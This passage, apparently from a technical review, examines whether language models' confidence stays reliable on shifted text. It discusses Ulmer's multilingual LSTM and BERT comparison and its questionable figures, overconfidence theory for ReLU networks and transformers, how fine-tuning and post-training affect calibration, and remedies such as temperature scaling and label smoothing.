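In the 2024 thesis, Ulmer gives a theoretical reason to expect confidence to be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Many simple classifiers are ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and acts as a linear function inside each one. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so as an input becomes stranger and moves further out, the gap between the logits usually keeps growing and the network becomes more confident.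 With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives over 99.99%.

Ulmer proves that, under a technical condition, maximum probability, entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values as a single input number grows towards infinity. The result also holds for ensembles. But text inputs can't grow this way, because a sentence is a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Transformers also have components that make this kind of proof much harder. For language models, the thesis therefore relies on experiments, and presents the 2022 study again.

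### Eight models in three languages

Five of the eight models were LSTMs. One was plain, one was an ensemble of ten, and three had randomness built in, so that repeated runs on the same sentence gave different predictions. Of these three, the Variational LSTM used Monte Carlo dropout, the Bayesian LSTM drew its weights from learned distributions, and the ST-τ LSTM moved at random between a few internal states.

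The other three started from a BERT pretrained in the relevant language. Variational BERT used Monte Carlo dropout. SNGP BERT had a final layer designed to lower confidence on inputs far from the training data. DDU BERT used a statistical model of the internal features from the training data, so it could treat unusual features as a sign of uncertainty. The study had no ordinary fine-tuned BERT to compare with the plain LSTM.

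Each language had its own task, and Ulmer and colleagues cut each training set to three sizes.

| Language | Task | Training sequences | Shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Identify what a voice command asks for | 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 | 1,000 commands outside every trained category |
| Danish | Mark names in news text | 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 | 109 sentences from tweets |
| Finnish | Label each word's part of speech | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 | 2,122 sentences from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

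The main measure was Kendall's tau between uncertainty and loss. In Danish and Finnish, the models label every token, so there is one tau for tokens and another for whole sentences, which uses each sentence's average uncertainty. The shifted English commands have no correct label and so no loss, which means the claim about errors on shifted text is based only on Danish and Finnish.

To check that the shifted text was different, Ulmer and colleagues trained a simple language model on each familiar training set and measured its perplexity, roughly how badly it predicts each token. Perplexity rose from 53 on the familiar test set to 120 on the shifted one for the English commands, and from 419 to 524 for Danish. In Finnish it fell from 1,375 to 1,285. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that perplexity is unreliable for Finnish because the language puts a lot of grammar into word endings and many word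 forms are rare. The models lost accuracy on the shifted Finnish text, so it was harder in some way.

### Danish and Finnish disagree

These are the results with the largest training sets. Each cell gives the figure on familiar text, then on shifted text. Tau is for tokens.

| Model | Danish: accuracy (%) | Danish: tau | Finnish: accuracy (%) | Finnish: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93 → 92 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 75 → 69 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
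| LSTM ensemble | 95 → 94 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 81 → 75 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| ST-τ LSTM | 92 → 92 | 0.50 → 0.48 | 76 → 71 | 0.31 → 0.21 |
| Bayesian LSTM | 93 → 93 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 27 → 26 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Variational LSTM | 90 → 90 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 27 → 26 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| DDU BERT | 92 → 89 | 0.56 → 0.25 | 87 → 81 | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Variational BERT | 94 → 89 | 0.42 → 0.17 | 87 → 81 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| SNGP BERT | 22 → 19 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 18 → 17 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

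The Danish results fit the conclusion well. DDU BERT had the best ranking score on news, but its score fell by more than half on tweets. Variational BERT's score also fell by more than half, while none of the five LSTMs' scores changed by more than 0.03. SNGP BERT mostly failed to learn the task, so its figures mean little.

In Finnish, every model that had learned the task, including the LSTMs, ranked less well on shifted text. The scores of DDU BERT and the plain LSTM each fell by about a third, leaving DDU BERT ahead, at 0.26 against 0.19. Variational BERT scored lower than the plain LSTM on both familiar and shifted Finnish. It also scored lower on familiar Danish, so even the claim that pretrained models do best on familiar text depends largely on DDU BERT.

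The Danish comparison has weaknesses beyond its size. The table's standard deviations, mostly 0.01 or less, measure variation between five training runs, so they can't be used to judge whether another 109 sentences would give the same result.

Names are also rare in the Danish data, so a model can reach high accuracy by marking almost nothing as a name. The macro F1 score corrects for this by weighting every label equally. The Bayesian LSTM, which had the best tau on tweets, had a macro F1 of 0.07. With 19 labels, a model that never marked a name would get about 0.05. The LSTM's uncertainty may have tracked its loss well simply because it was least confident in its "not a name" labels where there was a name.

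Pretraining also didn't bring its usual advantage in Danish. The LSTM ensemble had a macro F1 of 0.33 on news and 0.25 on tweets. Variational BERT, the better of the two working BERTs on news, had 0.29 and 0.17. Danish is a poor test of how pretraining affects confidence in general if pretraining hardly improved the answers.

Text length may also be a problem. The LSTMs worked with sequences of 35 tokens and the BERTs with 128, and many of the Danish tweets were very long. If Ulmer and colleagues cut the tweets at those limits, they scored the two kinds of model on partly different words.

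### Figures that don't add up

The tau values for tokens look too low. When a model labels a token correctly, its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is its maximum probability. Ranking correct tokens by maximum probability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by loss, and only pairs with at least one wrong token can be out of order. If a model gets a share $a$ of its tokens right, then, ignoring ties,

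$$\tau \ge a^2 - (1 - a^2) = 2a^2 - 1$$

The plain LSTM got 93% of the Danish news tokens right, so its tau should be at least 0.73. The table gives 0.50, even though that is the best result from several uncertainty measures, including maximum probability. DDU BERT's tau on tweets should be at least 0.58, and the table gives 0.25. Ulmer and colleagues gave more weight to the loss on rare labels during training, which could explain part of the gap if they did the same in the evaluation. The comparison between models may still be valid, since the same calculation presumably produced all the figures, but the values themselves are hard to interpret.

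The formula also shows that tau depends on accuracy. On the Danish tweets, DDU BERT lost three points of accuracy and Variational BERT lost five, while the LSTM lost one. Some of the BERTs' fall in tau may therefore reflect extra mistakes rather than a weaker link between uncertainty and mistakes.

For whole sentences, most of the Danish and Finnish correlations are negative. On Danish tweets, tau was −0.28 for the plain LSTM and −0.38 for DDU BERT. The paper doesn't make clear whether a negative correlation is good or bad. It first says that higher values of its uncertainty measures mean higher confidence, although entropy, one of the measures, works the other way round. It later interprets a negative correlation as higher uncertainty going with higher loss, which would be the desired behaviour but would make all the positive token results bad.

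The thesis repeats that explanation but calls the negative correlations "the antithesis of the desired outcome". The words "higher loss" are therefore probably a slip for "lower loss", and positive correlations are the desired result. If so, anyone choosing Danish tweets to double-check would have done better to pick those the model was most sure about. Ulmer suggests that a few tokens distort the sentence averages. In English, where each command gets a single label, the correlations on familiar text were strongly positive, from 0.57 to 0.87.

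The ECE figures don't help either, because they barely vary within a language. They run from 77.0 to 78.0 in English, 16.4 to 17.2 in Danish and 6.0 to 6.9 in Finnish, on both familiar and shifted text, even though accuracy in Finnish ranges from 17% to 87%. At least some of the figures must be wrong. DDU BERT labelled 79% of the English commands correctly, and the smallest set of labels holding 95% of its probability contained 1.5 labels on average. It was therefore usually very confident and usually right, which is incompatible with an ECE of 77 points. The thesis restates these numbers as fractions, such as 0.77, but the pattern is the same.

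The paper also reports the adaptive calibration error, which the thesis omits. This variant of ECE puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and it does vary. DDU BERT had a far lower error than the plain LSTM in English (0.00 against 0.49) but a higher one on Danish tweets (0.21 against 0.10), and the two tied on shifted Finnish text. These results are less favourable to pretraining than the paper's summary, which reports generally lower calibration errors for BERT models on every measure.

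Even the plain LSTM's probabilities look suspicious. In Danish, its 95% sets contained all 19 labels, which is possible only if every label has more than 5% of the probability. The top label would then have less than 10%, although the model is right 93% of the time. Yet the sets from the ensemble of ten LSTMs contained only 1.6 labels on average, and an averaged prediction can't be more confident than the most confident member's prediction. Unless the ensemble's members behaved very differently from the single LSTM, one of the two figures is wrong. If the LSTM's figure is right, its confidence ranked tokens fairly well but was useless as a probability.

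### When more training data hurts

Ulmer and colleagues kept the mix of labels and sentence lengths roughly constant when they cut the training sets. They also trained for the same number of steps whatever the size of the set, so a model with 1,000 Danish sentences was trained on each one about four times as often as a model with 4,000.

On the Danish tweets, the models with the least training data had the highest correlations between uncertainty and loss. DDU BERT's correlation for tokens fell early in training and then partly recovered. The LSTMs were also affected, but only in their correlations for whole sentences. More data made the BERTs better at labelling names and at telling tweets from news, so a developer who watched only those two results would not have seen that the error ranking was getting worse.

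Ulmer and colleagues found a harmful effect of extra data in one small Danish dataset, but the Finnish and English results in their appendix limit how far that finding generalizes. In Finnish, more data improved DDU BERT's ranking of tokens more than any other model's. In English, where the only test of ranking used familiar text, Variational BERT's ranking got worse with more data, but its accuracy fell as well, and the other models hardly changed. Ulmer and colleagues think the Danish training sets fall in the range where size matters most, while the smallest English and Finnish sets may already be large enough. That is plausible, but each language also had a different task, so the study can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of the task.

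They speculate that fine-tuning makes a model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) develops this idea for calibration. The number of steps was the same for every training size, so any such forgetting would have to depend on the training data rather than on how long the model trained.

### Spotting tweets without spotting mistakes

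The Danish BERTs' uncertainty distinguished unfamiliar tweets from news much better than the LSTMs' did. All three BERTs had an AUROC of 0.86, while the plain LSTM had 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the LSTM ensemble had 0.60. Yet the two BERTs that had learned the task were worse than the LSTM at ranking their errors on those tweets by uncertainty.

These results are compatible because shift detection compares tweets with news, while error ranking compares tokens within the tweets. If a model becomes less confident about everything in a tweet, including the easy words, its uncertainty will identify tweets well but won't show which of its labels are wrong. Recognising unusual text evidently doesn't require much competence at the task. SNGP BERT, an extreme case, got only about a fifth of the Danish tokens right, but its uncertainty still separated tweets from news as well as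 the other BERTs' did.

A model with a low ECE can also rank its answers poorly, as the film-review classifier did by giving every answer 70% confidence. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in every news label and 80% in every tweet label, and is right exactly that often. Its ECE is zero on both, and its confidence separates tweets from news perfectly but doesn't help find the wrong tweet labels.

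The favourable results for pretraining concern calibration, the kind of reliability that this model has. Desai and Durrett found that pretrained models had lower ECE than older ones under some shifts, and Dan and Roth found the same for larger pretrained models compared with smaller ones. Neither study measured whether confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, so pretrained models could be better calibrated on shifted text but worse at this ranking.

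That reconciliation is possible, but these studies don't establish it. The ECE results come from English tasks with one answer per example and tens or hundreds of thousands of training examples. Ulmer and colleagues found the drop in ranking with a few thousand Danish sentences and a label for every token, and their own ECE figures can't supply the missing evidence. Testing the reconciliation would require running pretrained and unpretrained models on the same shifted data and properly reporting both ECE and ranking.

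The BERTs' advantage in detection didn't extend to English or Finnish, either. In English, the LSTM ensemble was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.92, while DDU BERT and the plain LSTM both had 0.88. In Finnish, the ensemble led again, with 0.67 to DDU BERT's 0.61. Hendrycks and colleagues found a wide margin for pretrained models on English film reviews, but here the BERTs had one only in Danish.

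For someone deciding which answers to withhold, confidence that no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones is a worse problem than a higher ECE. A new temperature might correct the average confidence, but it would barely change the order of the answers.

### Later tests

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 2022 comparison. The thesis reports the same experiments and largely the same figures, so it adds an interpretation but no independent support. It acknowledges that three European languages written in the Latin alphabet are a narrow sample.

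Chen and colleagues provide the best later evidence on ranking, reporting T5's average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned the model on MNLI, then tested it on HANS, whose examples have misleading word overlap, and on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
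|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 86.5 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 12.4 |
| HANS | 55.1 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 3.7 |
| ANLI | 31.3 | 83.8 | 86.4 | −2.6 |

The gap between T5's confidence in its right and wrong answers was smaller on HANS, and on ANLI T5 was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on ANLI from 54 points to 44, but T5 was still 3.4 points more confident in its wrong answers. Label smoothing didn't make it more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones either.

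This supports part of the case, because it shows that a pretrained model's confidence can stop separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar text, and the finding doesn't depend on just 109 sentences. But both shifted sets were designed to exploit models' weaknesses, so they are harsher than a change from news to tweets. Chen and colleagues also didn't test an LSTM on them, so their results can't show that a model without pretraining would have separated right answers from wrong ones better, which is the most surprising part of what Ulmer and colleagues claimed.

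Newer work covers many more languages but measures the effects of instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests with good answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested generative models on two benchmarks, one with 29 languages and the other with 42. The tuning examples came from languages with plenty of data. Afterwards, the models' confidence could rise considerably even in languages with little data, while their accuracy there improved slightly or not at all, so their calibration got worse.

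As in the Danish experiment, training on one kind of text made confidence less trustworthy on another. The resemblance is limited because the 2026 finding concerns the level of confidence, not how well it ranks errors, and there was no comparison with models that hadn't been pretrained. Some of the damage also appears avoidable, since label smoothing improved calibration across all the languages without any tuning examples from those with little data.

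## The case that later training does the damage

The rise in confidence after instruction tuning fits a third view, that pretraining produces reliable confidence and later training damages it. On this view, a fine-tuned BERT is better calibrated than an LSTM but still badly calibrated on tweets because fine-tuning removes only part of the benefit of pretraining.

Some of the evidence comes from encoders fine-tuned on one task, and some from generative models after post-training, the further training on examples and rewards that turns them into assistants. People often cite the two together, but fine-tuned encoders tend to stay well calibrated on familiar data and become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, while post-trained assistants are often overconfident even on standard benchmarks.

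### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, by He, Chen and Zhu, first tests RoBERTa on filling in hidden words, the one task it can do before fine-tuning. They hid 15% of the tokens in seven datasets, the same share as in pretraining, then 30% and 50%, and measured the ECE of the model's guesses each time. One dataset, WikiText-103, consists of Wikipedia articles and was part of the pretraining text. The other six are Desai and Durrett's three pairs. He, Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the familiar dataset in each pair and tested it on both. The last column shows those results.

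| Dataset | ECE on words, 15% hidden | ECE on words, 50% hidden | ECE on the task after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3.9 | 4.3 | no task |
| SNLI (familiar) | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Quora (familiar) | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 7.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 5.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

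Masking half the words raised ECE by at most 3 points, and He, Chen and Zhu conclude that the pretrained model's confidence is robust to large shifts. That conclusion is generous for SNLI and MNLI, where ECE roughly doubled. Tweets had the highest ECE at every level of masking, so the model's confidence was not equally reliable on all text even before fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, ECE was below the 15% word figure on all three familiar datasets and above it on all three shifted ones. The third view predicts this pattern, although the columns measure different tasks.

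He, Chen and Zhu then took the model fine-tuned on Quora question pairs and plotted its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each text, for examples from Quora, Twitter and Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, texts from different sources lay in different areas of the plot. Fine-tuning spread the Quora examples out but made the sources hard to distinguish. Average confidence rose on all three sources during training. It was highest throughout on the Wikipedia text, which is unrelated to the task, and approached 100% there after three passes through the training data.

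### How merging could produce overconfidence

The last layer of a classifier sees only the representation $h$. With two labels, confidence depends on the gap $g$ between their scores:

$$g = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|g|}}$$

Fine-tuning sets $w$ and $b$. Two texts with the same $h$ get the same confidence, however different they look to a reader.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving paraphrases to one side of the boundary $g = 0$ and non-paraphrases to the other. It continues to move them after every training example is on the correct side, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4, and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes the same effect in transformers, where training enlarges the outputs because larger outputs raise confidence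 and reduce the loss. Most Quora pairs therefore end up far from the boundary.

Every training example comes from Quora, so the loss does nothing to preserve the differences between Quora, Twitter and Wikipedia. If the network stops representing those differences, it will represent a Wikipedia passage among the Quora pairs, most of which are far from the decision boundary. If the passage's two logits differ by 5, the model gives it 99.3% confidence, the same as a clear-cut Quora pair with that gap. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because with two labels it doesn't change which texts get higher confidence than others.

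The evidence that merging is the cause is only suggestive. The plots flatten hundreds of dimensions into two, which can distort distances. The merging and the rise in confidence happened in the same training run, but either could have occurred without the other. Methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state usually lowered ECE on shifted data. But one model trained this way kept Wikipedia text clearly separate in its representations and still had less sensible confidence on that text than a closely related model, so keeping the sources apart evidently isn't enough to make confidence sensible.

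The Wikipedia result also seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, whose RoBERTa model was usually less confident on unrelated text than on film reviews. The tasks may explain the difference. A newsgroup post about motorcycles gives no reason to choose "positive" or "negative", but "not a paraphrase" is a reasonable label for a passage that isn't two versions of one question. If RoBERTa chose that label, its confidence near 100% is easier to justify.

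### Overconfidence without forgetting

The argument in Ulmer's thesis that ReLU networks become more confident far from their training data doesn't depend on forgetting. It comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). Within each region where such a network is linear, the gap between two labels' scores is $g(x) = v \cdot x + c$, where $v$ and $c$ are fixed.

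Now multiply the input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually stay in one for good, and from then on

$$g(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + c$$

Unless $v \cdot x$ is zero, the gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows, and confidence approaches 100%. With $v \cdot x = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. With a temperature of 2, confidence still reaches 99.3%, but at $\alpha = 20$. Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers don't behave this way. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored points, give all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those points.

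The thesis repeats an extension to ensembles and other uncertainty measures that Ulmer and Cinà first proved in *Know Your Limits* (2020). An ensemble's uncertainty needn't settle at zero. If two members become certain of opposite labels, their average stays at 50/50. The proof doesn't cover discrete inputs such as words, or GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that BERT uses.

Normalisation is a further obstacle. A standard transformer normalises its final representation before the output layer reads it. The usual method subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned factor from a list $\gamma$, and adds a learned list $\beta$. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that this limits the length of the result, whatever the input. For a linear output layer with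 two labels, it follows that

$$|g| \le \|w\|\left(\max|\gamma|\,\sqrt{d} + \|\beta\|\right) + |b|$$

The gap therefore can't grow without limit, and the far-from-data theorem doesn't hold for these transformers. Naim and colleagues add that normalisation inside the network wouldn't be enough to limit it. Each block adds its output to a running total that includes the original input, and that total can still grow.

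*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives a more favourable result for extremely wide, fully connected networks trained from random weights. One normalisation layer anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output bounded. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since some networks with normalisation can fit the training data as well as possible and still have no bound on their output. The theory covers networks that predict numbers, so it doesn't settle what happens to a fine-tuned classifier.

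A bound on the gap does little to limit confidence. The base version of BERT has $d = 768$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 27.7. If every factor in $\gamma$ is 1, $\beta$ and $b$ are zero, and $w$ has length 1, the gap can reach 27.7, at which point the other label has a probability of about one in a trillion. If $w$ has length 0.2 instead, confidence can still reach 99.6%.

A bounded output can also be badly wrong. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a mathematical function from examples of its values. The models were nearly exact on functions like those in training, but when the functions took larger values, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits. Retraining without the final normalisation removed the hard limit, but the models still failed on these functions.

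Only the last step of the theorem carries over to transformers, in which a linear layer becomes more confident as a representation moves away from the decision boundary. But this explanation requires unfamiliar text to be represented far from the training examples, whereas merging requires it to be represented among them. The model that kept Wikipedia separate was still overconfident, which suggests that preventing merging can leave the overconfidence that comes from distance.

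### Base models and assistants

For generative models, the best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it as finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Comparing models before and after post-training is more direct here than for RoBERTa, because a base model (one that has only been pretrained) can already answer multiple-choice questions.

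Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested six newer pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. With the same plain prompt, average ECE was 6.2 points for the base models and 19.3 for the post-trained ones. The post-trained models' average rose to 22.0 with the chat format that assistants normally receive. Accuracy improved by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format.

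The averages combine very different results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's ECE rose from 5.7 to 10.9, and the smallest Gemma's from 6.2 to 42.1. That Gemma answered 58% of the questions correctly, so a model with the same accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of about 42 on the usual definition.

The chat format affects confidence partly because it marks who gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer and measured the probability they assigned to it being true. This probability was on average 16 points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own rather than the user's. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on the prompt, although most of the increase in ECE appeared without the chat format.

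*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, tested calibration on free-text answers. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically overconfident.

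They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had then been trained with direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The comparison suggests that the kind of later training matters more than whether a model has had any.

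### Why training by reward raises confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the pretraining loss, which rewards accurate confidence. They argue that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to correct, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. Tuning on example answers uses the same kind of loss, but training by reward or preference doesn't, so it gives no reason to expect calibration.

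A small calculation shows how accuracy can rise while calibration falls. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the better one is right 70% of the time. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives that answer 70% of the time. Now suppose training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the better answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

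$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The share of right answers is highest at $q = 1$. Raising $q$ from 70% to 100% increases that share from 58% to 70%, but the model then gives the same answer every time and is wrong in 30% of cases. Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, which weakens the pressure towards $q = 1$ but doesn't remove it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a related problem with benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

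Later training does not explain every case of poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were poorly calibrated and underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, which is how people now commonly use models on hard problems. On school-level problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, although it often had only a weak plurality.

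Tuning on examples can also do damage. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) further trained a post-trained Qwen model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Confidence measured before the model began reasoning became worse at separating easy problems from hard ones, with average AUROC falling from 0.59 to 0.53. The training loss was of a kind that should favour calibration, but good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence ranks problems well by difficulty.

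Calibration does not always get worse after later training. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, calibration improved after fine-tuning more often than it worsened. However, some of these models were built on a language model already tuned for chat, so the comparison did not start from a true base model. Calibration can also differ greatly between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

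### Good at words, untested on the task

The main objection to the third view is that a model can be well calibrated at predicting words without being well calibrated at a task. RoBERTa's pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for hidden words, many of which are easy to guess from grammar alone. That doesn't measure how well it could judge whether two tweets are paraphrases. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa had no output for that question, so it may never have had reliable confidence in the answer, and He, Chen and Zhu couldn't show that fine-tuning destroyed it.

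The objection is weaker for generative models, because they can answer the same questions before and after post-training. But the main before-and-after comparisons use standard benchmarks, and Nakkiran and colleagues limit their theory to test data that resembles a sizeable part of the pretraining text. They expect the theory to fail, for example, on questions about common misconceptions, where the pretraining text often contains the wrong answer.

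| Study | What it compares | Same task before and after? | Shifted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Chen and Zhu | RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base and post-trained models | Yes | No |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base and post-trained models | Yes | No |
| *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* | Models before and after instruction tuning | Yes | Yes, other languages |

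Two further studies come close to testing whether later training makes confidence less reliable on unfamiliar text. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reworded questions for Llama 2. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat version's answers varied more with the wording. This compares the model before and after later training, but rewording is a mild shift. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unfamiliar domains and reported that a temperature fitted to one domain often fails on another. However, its four starting models had already been through preference training and were chosen partly for their poor calibration, so the results can't show how the base models would have done.

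The multilingual study is therefore the closest to a direct test, and the harm it found supports the third view. But the languages missing from the tuning data were also scarce in pretraining. The harm also came from tuning on examples, which did little damage to Mistral on familiar questions. Training by reward could behave differently under shift, but none of these comparisons measures that effect starting from a base model.

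## What reliability under shift costs in ordinary accuracy

If later training makes confidence less reliable, developers could do less of it or do it more gently, but they might lose some of the accuracy it adds. The post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were on average 3.7 points more accurate than their base versions, though their Brier scores were 6.5 points worse (on a scale of 0 to 100). A developer who wants reliable confidence on unfamiliar text therefore needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose on familiar text.

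Improving reliability under shift may make a model less accurate on familiar questions, or it may leave accuracy unchanged but worsen calibration on them. Some remedies cause only one of these problems, and a few seem to cause neither.

### Lowering confidence everywhere

Desai and Durrett tried two remedies, temperature scaling and label smoothing, on BERT and RoBERTa. They fitted the temperature on familiar data, and for label smoothing they set the training target for the correct label to 90% instead of 100%. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in points.

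| Remedy | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | Quora | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.84 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 7.86 | 0.76 | 11.22 |
| Label smoothing | 6.38 | 4.50 | 6.11 | 8.91 | 8.81 | 2.14 |

Label smoothing cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) on HellaSWAG from 11.93 points to 2.14, but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. It made RoBERTa's calibration worse on all three familiar datasets and on MNLI, one of the shifted ones. Averaged over the six datasets, RoBERTa's ECE rose from 5.2 to 6.1. BERT's calibration improved on all three shifted datasets, but its average ECE still rose from 6.0 to 6.5. The 2022 comparison of fine-tuning losses by Xiao, Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with smoothed models better calibrated on shifted data than on familiar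 data.

Most of these figures can be explained if smoothing lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar text. Suppose RoBERTa was overconfident by 1.8 points on SWAG and 11.9 on HellaSWAG, and smoothing took 10 points off its confidence on both. It would then be underconfident by 8.2 points on SWAG and still overconfident by 1.9 on HellaSWAG, close to the measured errors of 8.81 and 2.14. Taking 8 points off reproduces the SNLI and MNLI results almost as well. RoBERTa was only 3.6 points overconfident on MNLI before smoothing, so smoothing made it underconfident there. This all assumes that smoothing left accuracy unchanged, which can't be checked because Desai and Durrett report only ECE for the smoothed models.

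In general, suppose a model is overconfident by $f$ points on familiar text and by a larger amount, $s$, on shifted text. Subtracting the same amount $d$ from its confidence on both leaves errors of $|f-d|$ and $|s-d|$, and

$$|f - d| + |s - d| \;\ge\; s - f$$

For SWAG and HellaSWAG, the two errors must therefore add up to at least 10.2 points for any $d$. With label smoothing, they added up to 10.95.

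The TwitterPPDB result doesn't fit this account. Lowering confidence by 8 points should have left an error of about 1.6, but the measured ECE was 8.91. Smoothed confidence was probably too high in some bins and too low in others, and these errors add up in ECE instead of canceling as they would in an average.

A temperature is also a single setting, although it lowers some answers' confidence more than others'. Desai and Durrett fitted a separate temperature to each dataset. For RoBERTa, the best values were 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, close enough that the SNLI temperature also worked on MNLI. The best value was 1.39 for Quora pairs but 2.79 for tweets. If the two labels' scores differ by 5, a temperature of 1.39 gives a confidence of 97%, while 2.79 gives 86%. No single temperature suits both datasets, and finding the one for tweets requires labelled tweets.

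The best temperatures differed more between the commonsense datasets. For BERT, they were 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. Because the SWAG value makes the model very slightly more confident, using it on HellaSWAG raised BERT's calibration error from 12.62 points to 12.83.

Adding temperature scaling to label smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG further, from 8.81 to 11.40, even though a temperature fitted on familiar data should have corrected the smoothed models' underconfidence there. One possible explanation is that Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature to smoothed labels. Fitting it to unsmoothed labels would probably have improved calibration on SWAG and lost much of the gain on HellaSWAG.

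A method can avoid this trade-off if it can lower confidence by different amounts on familiar and unfamiliar text. The film-review classifier in the worked example was overconfident by 5 points on film reviews and 35 on restaurant reviews. Subtracting the same amount from both leaves errors that total at least 30 points, but subtracting 5 from the first and 35 from the second reduces the average error on each to zero.

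The classifier gives film reviews and restaurant reviews the same probabilities, so a repair that uses only those probabilities has to treat them alike. To treat them differently, a method needs other information, such as the network's internal representation of the text. That representation won't help if fine-tuning has made the two kinds of text indistinguishable in it, as He, Chen and Zhu suspected it does.

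### Staying close to the pretrained model

He, Chen and Zhu tested that suspicion in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* by fine-tuning RoBERTa in ways that keep it closer to its pretrained state. They used the same three pairs of datasets and, unlike Desai and Durrett, reported accuracy for every method.

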